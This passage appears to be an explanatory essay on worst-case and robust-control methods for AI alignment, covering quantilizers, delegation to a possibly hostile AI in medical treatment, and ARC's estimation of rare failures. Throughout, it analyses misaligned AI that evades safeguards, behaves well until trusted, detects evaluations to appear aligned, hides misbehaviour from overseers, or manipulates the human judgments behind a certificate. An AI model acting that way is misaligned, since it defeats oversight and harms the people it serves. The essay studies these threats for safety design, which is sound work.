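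A designer could also keep the average and give catastrophes a very large penalty. This works if the designer knows how likely they are, but *Low probability estimation*, a talk on rare failures, warns that a tiny probability can rise sharply when conditions change. Suppose one input in a trillion makes a model do something disastrous. Ordinary users may never type it, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every time. Averages are therefore a poor guide when the stakes are high and conditions can change, though this objection doesn't apply to many everyday uses of AI.

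### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks people confuse several reasons for worst-case thinking, including these:

- Something is optimizing against the designer, as when a misaligned AI looks for a plan whose dangers its overseers will miss.
- Most of the possibilities are bad, although nothing is deliberately choosing a bad one.
- A solution for the hardest case also covers easier ones. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false.
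- Many failures are individually unlikely, but there are enough of them that it is worth removing each one.
- Extra work may make the most difference in situations that are worse than expected.

An opponent is the only direct justification for assuming that the worst member of a set will occur. Suppose a system has 1,000 weak points and engineers repair 999 of them. If accidents strike at random, the repairs prevent 99.9% of failures, but they barely hinder an opponent who can find the remaining weak point.

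Both situations can arise with the same AI system. Shlegeris notes that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, isn't trying to produce a dangerous model. The risk at that stage depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training could produce, so halving their share halves the risk. If training does produce a misaligned model, that model may search for gaps in its safeguards, and closing half of them may achieve very little. A max-min objective is therefore better suited to designing safeguards than to choosing a training method.

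### Describing wrong values without listing them

Designers can't easily list the ways a reward function might misrepresent what people want. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues that a probability distribution over possible values doesn't solve the problem, because the designer can get the distribution wrong too. Demski prefers to imagine an adversary with limited power to deceive the agent about the true values, and to look for a policy that does well whatever the adversary does.

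Demski's main example is the quantilizer. It ranks a reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. If the actions do hidden harm that averages h under the reference policy, the quantilizer's average hidden harm is therefore at most h/q. With h = 0.001 and q = 1%, the limit is 0.1, however the adversary distributes the harm among the actions.

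This partly answers the objection that nobody can write down the set, since a single number, h, describes it. But one can object that choosing the adversary's power is no easier than choosing a probability distribution. The designer has to estimate h for harms that the proxy doesn't measure, which is much like estimating the correlation r between a proxy and the true reward. The guarantee also weakens over a sequence of decisions. If an agent picks from the better half of its options 100 times in a row, some sequences become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy, and the limit on hidden harm is useless. Choosing once among complete plans avoids this, but then the reference policy has to produce good complete plans reasonably often.

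Worst-case sets are easier to defend when their limits apply to something measurable. *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, a text on robot control, gives the example of a drone that won't crash as long as wind gusts stay below 35 miles per hour. Stating and checking this limit may be more practical than working out how likely each wind speed is. Designers can rarely check the errors in a proxy reward this way.

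### An AI that might be an enemy

Whether a worst-case policy is still useful depends on what the set contains. The robust reactor policies lost some performance but kept the temperature under control. The results are much worse if the set includes an AI whose goals are the opposite of its designer's. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who can delegate decisions to an AI without knowing whether it is aligned.

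Their main example is medical treatment. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows the share p of each age group that would benefit. The AI also knows how scans, clinical notes, and other information predict which patients would benefit. An aligned AI uses this knowledge to maximize the designer's payoff, and a misaligned one uses it to minimize that payoff.

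The designer has two safeguards:

- A treatment rate fixes the share of each group that receives treatment, so the AI chooses only which patients fill the quota. An auditor can check the rate without understanding the AI's reasoning.
- Input limits restrict how much the information can reveal. Whatever the AI learns about a patient, the chance that treatment helps has to stay between a lower limit and an upper limit.

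In a group with p = 4/9, no input limits and a treatment rate of 4/9, the best case is that the AI treats exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of +4/9 per person in the group. The worst case is that it treats only patients who are harmed, for −4/9. Lowering the rate moves both payoffs toward zero by the same amount. Fudenberg and Liang prove that without input limits the best available trade-off is one for one, whatever the value of p.

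Now suppose the only extra information is a test. Every patient who tests positive would benefit from treatment, as would a third of those who test negative. One patient in six tests positive, and the designer sets the treatment rate at 1/6. An aligned AI treats the patients who tested positive, for a gain of 1/6. A misaligned AI treats patients who tested negative, but a third of them benefit, so the loss is 1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

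The test works because it can identify patients who are sure to benefit, but not patients who are sure to be harmed. For groups where most patients benefit, the best limits are reversed, so the AI can identify clear harm but not clear benefit.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

Fudenberg and Liang choose between such designs with the Hurwicz criterion, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. It gives each design a score of

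η × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − η) × (best-case payoff)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is the max-min objective, and at η = 0 the designer looks only at the best case. For the group with p = 4/9, the best designs are as follows:

| Weight on the worst case (η) | Lower input limit | Treatment rate | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 0.44 | +0.44 | −0.44 |
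| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.12 |
| 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.17 | +0.17 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.06 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 or more | Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff pairs in the last two columns lie on what Fudenberg and Liang call the risk-reward frontier, where a designer can't improve the best case without making the worst case worse.

A designer who uses pure max-min gains nothing from the AI, because no combination of safeguards raises the worst case above the payoff from ignoring the AI. This is a serious objection to max-min as a general rule for alignment. If the set includes a fully hostile AI and the designer can do without AI, the rule recommends doing without it even when the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain. The Hurwicz criterion allows degrees of caution and favors using AI first in groups where treatment helps about half the patients. In the paper's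 example, as the caution parameter η rises, the designer stops using the AI at about 0.56 for patients over 75 (10% of whom benefit from treatment), at 0.71 for those aged 40 to 75 (70% benefit), and at 0.90 for those aged 18 to 39 (44% benefit).

The weight η applies only to the best and worst outcomes and isn't the probability that the AI is misaligned. The criterion therefore treats two designs as equal if they have the same extremes, even if one usually does much worse. A large enough best case can also outweigh a catastrophic worst case. That may be acceptable for treatment decisions spread over many patients, but it fits poorly with the concern about irreversible failures, for which a designer would want a separate hard limit.

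The model also assumes that the AI is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile, and that the designer chooses once, without learning from experience. Fudenberg and Liang suggest extending it to designers who delegate a little at first and watch the results. Doing so would reveal something about the AI but risk early harm, and a hostile AI could presumably behave well until it had more discretion.

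In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht argues that people hate robust control because its worst-case rules give them conservative policies, though he agrees with its advocates that unmodelled uncertainty is everywhere. Both points apply to AI. Developers who won't accept a small loss in performance will have little interest in a rule that would stop them from deploying at all.

### Searching, proving and estimating

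Even a well-chosen set is useless if no method can find a policy that behaves acceptably across it. Christiano has suggested three approaches for neural networks: adversarial training, formal verification and inspection of the network's internals.

Adversarial training can miss failures because the world will test a system more thoroughly than any adversary can. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day of searching then reaches the 16th failure, a year the 24th, and a year on a million computers only the 44th. An adversary that can inspect the network or directly alter its internal computations may do better, but with too much freedom it can cause failures that no real input would produce.

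Formal verification would cover every input, but it needs an exact statement of what counts as a failure, and proofs about large networks are very hard. Christiano hopes to verify only an easy property that the model satisfies by a wide margin. If developers instead inspect models and repeatedly discard those in which they see a problem, the remaining models may have problems that inspection misses.

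The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now pursues something weaker than a worst-case proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple scheme in which a "catastrophe detector" labels a model's outputs and adversarial training uses the labels. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats the frequency of catastrophe as a quantity to estimate, and proposes training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Running the model and counting failures won't provide such an estimate, because the failures can be too rare to observe. *Where did D go*, a critique of ARC's work, considers a failure that occurs once in a quintillion samples. At a million samples per second, it would take about 32,000 years on average to see one.

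ARC therefore wants to calculate the frequency from an explanation of how the network works. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) estimates about a 10% chance of achieving the most ambitious version of this before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The calculated frequency would also depend on an assumed distribution of inputs, which would bring back some of the difficulties that worst-case sets were supposed to avoid.

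Recht is sceptical of both optimization and robust control. *At least it's an ethos?* argues that, except for LQR, optimal control problems of reasonable complexity are intractable and fragile. With uncertain measurements, the exact problem is at best PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for it, and at worst no algorithm can solve it. Designers can add robustness to the formulation, but this makes it harder to compute and to understand. These results concern exact solutions, and approximate methods often work well. Still, a designer can't assume that a trained agent has optimized the objective in the theorem, whether average or worst-case.

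### Securing the right property

Christiano makes the task easier by asking for protection only against malign failures, in which the system remains competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. He hopes these can be avoided. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, where the system meets something unfamiliar and behaves erratically. This is a much weaker requirement than performing well everywhere. It also gives developers a way to detect the problem, because a malign failure has to use abilities that the model exercised during training, and they can look for signs of it there.

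Christiano acknowledges that the distinction isn't always clear. If a system guesses people's preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for the best plan, an innocent mistake causes it to work competently towards the wrong goal.

Training also acts on behaviour, while alignment also concerns the reasons for that behaviour. Developers can create situations that tempt a model to misbehave and penalize it when it does. As *Returning to ARC* explains, this may produce a model that still seeks reward and has learned only to avoid penalties. A model that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would also look aligned in every evaluation. If these models can always tell that they are being evaluated, adding harder evaluations to the set doesn't distinguish them from an aligned model. This seems a deeper problem than conservatism, because a policy can fully satisfy the max-min objective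 and still be dangerous.

One possible reply is to secure a property of the model's internal reasoning instead of its outputs, which ARC's explanations are meant to make possible. Another is to limit what the AI can do whatever its motives are, as the treatment quotas do. The quotas are the easier option today, but they certify the arrangement around the AI and leave open whether the AI itself is aligned.

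### When the agent outgrows the set

A model of a reactor goes out of date slowly, as parts wear, but an AI system can change much more between versions, and its own actions can change the conditions that the worst-case set describes.

The treatment example shows how greater capability can invalidate a guarantee. The designer limited the worst-case loss to 1/18 by assuming that the AI could never find patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. Suppose a newer AI can infer from the wording of clinical notes which patients the treatment will harm. With the same patients and treatment rate, the worst-case loss triples to 1/6. With η = 0.625, the score falls from +1/36 to −1/24, so the designer should not have delegated.

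Demski describes a similar problem with quantilizers. Today, very few of the things a person might do to solve a problem involve building a powerful optimizer. If advanced AI tools become common, building a powerful optimizer could become ordinary, and a quantilizer might do it without choosing anything unusual. The limit of h/q would still hold, but it would be weaker because h would have risen.

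An agent may also interfere with the checks. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that if developers penalize misbehaviour whenever they detect it, a penalty-avoiding AI has an incentive to prevent them from detecting it and regaining control. He puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, partly because people may eventually be unable to recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

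The best reply is that designers can revise the set with every new version, just as roboticists correct their simulators after each deployment. Christiano's own account gives this some support. He sees no conceptually surprising change between a model that hacks into a company to gain reward and one that would try to take over a government, so designers may be able to foresee the kind of failure, if not its scale. But revising the set doesn't help with irreversible failures.

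### Robust control as the engineer

Robust control can also help without certifying the learned policy. *The driver and the engineer* (Bernat, Chen, Doyle et al., 2020) compares reinforcement learning to a racing driver and robust control to the engineer who builds the car. Robust control helps to choose sensors and actuators and to work out why performance is poor. In *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, Matni describes a similar division of labour, in which machine learning uses data to reduce uncertainty and robust control uses feedback to cope with what remains.

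Bernat and colleagues tested the idea on a system with two states and one action:

x₁(t+1) = (1 + α)x₁(t) + u(t) + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t) + w₂(t)

If α is zero, the action moves both states by the same amount and can't change the difference between them, so noise makes the difference drift without limit. If α is large, the first state is very unstable. The lowest achievable cost is roughly ten times higher at α = 0.02 and at α = 8 than at α = 0.6.

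With enough data, a policy-gradient method came close to the lowest possible cost in all three cases. But someone using it at α = 0.02 would see only a high cost, and might keep adjusting the algorithm when the remedy was a second actuator. A second method first estimated the system's equations, from which a user can see that the action barely controls one combination of states.

Estimated models also made failing controllers look good. At α = 0.02, with little data, many of the controllers designed from these models were unstable on the true system, and most of the unstable ones had estimated costs below the lowest cost that any controller could achieve. A designer who knows this theoretical limit can recognize such an estimate as impossible and distrust the model that produced it. The same check could expose some faulty proxy rewards, but only for tasks simple enough to have a known limit.

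### Narrow sets and the broad claim

Narrow uses of worst-case sets need fewer of the six premises, or need them only for a short time and under known conditions:

| Use | What the set contains | How to check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone | Gusts up to 35 miles per hour | Measure the wind | Stronger gusts and other faults |
| Stress-testing a reward | Different weights on known features | Have people judge the resulting behaviour | Features that nobody listed |
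| Delegating treatment | Aligned and hostile AIs with limited inputs | Audit treatment rates and test what the inputs reveal | Inferences that the tests missed |
| Certifying an agent's alignment | Every relevant environment and the true reward | No known method | Unknown |

Stress-testing requires especially little of the set, because finding a bad policy is useful even if the set omits the true reward, whereas a certificate is reassuring only if the set is complete.

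The uses also differ in whether the agent can influence the check. A drone doesn't alter the anemometer, and a treatment quota is easy to audit because the AI doesn't count the patients. A general certificate would rely on people's judgments of an agent's behaviour, and a sufficiently capable agent could influence those judgments. The agent's designer would then also need a guarantee that the evidence for the certificate is independent of the agent, which a larger uncertainty set can't provide.
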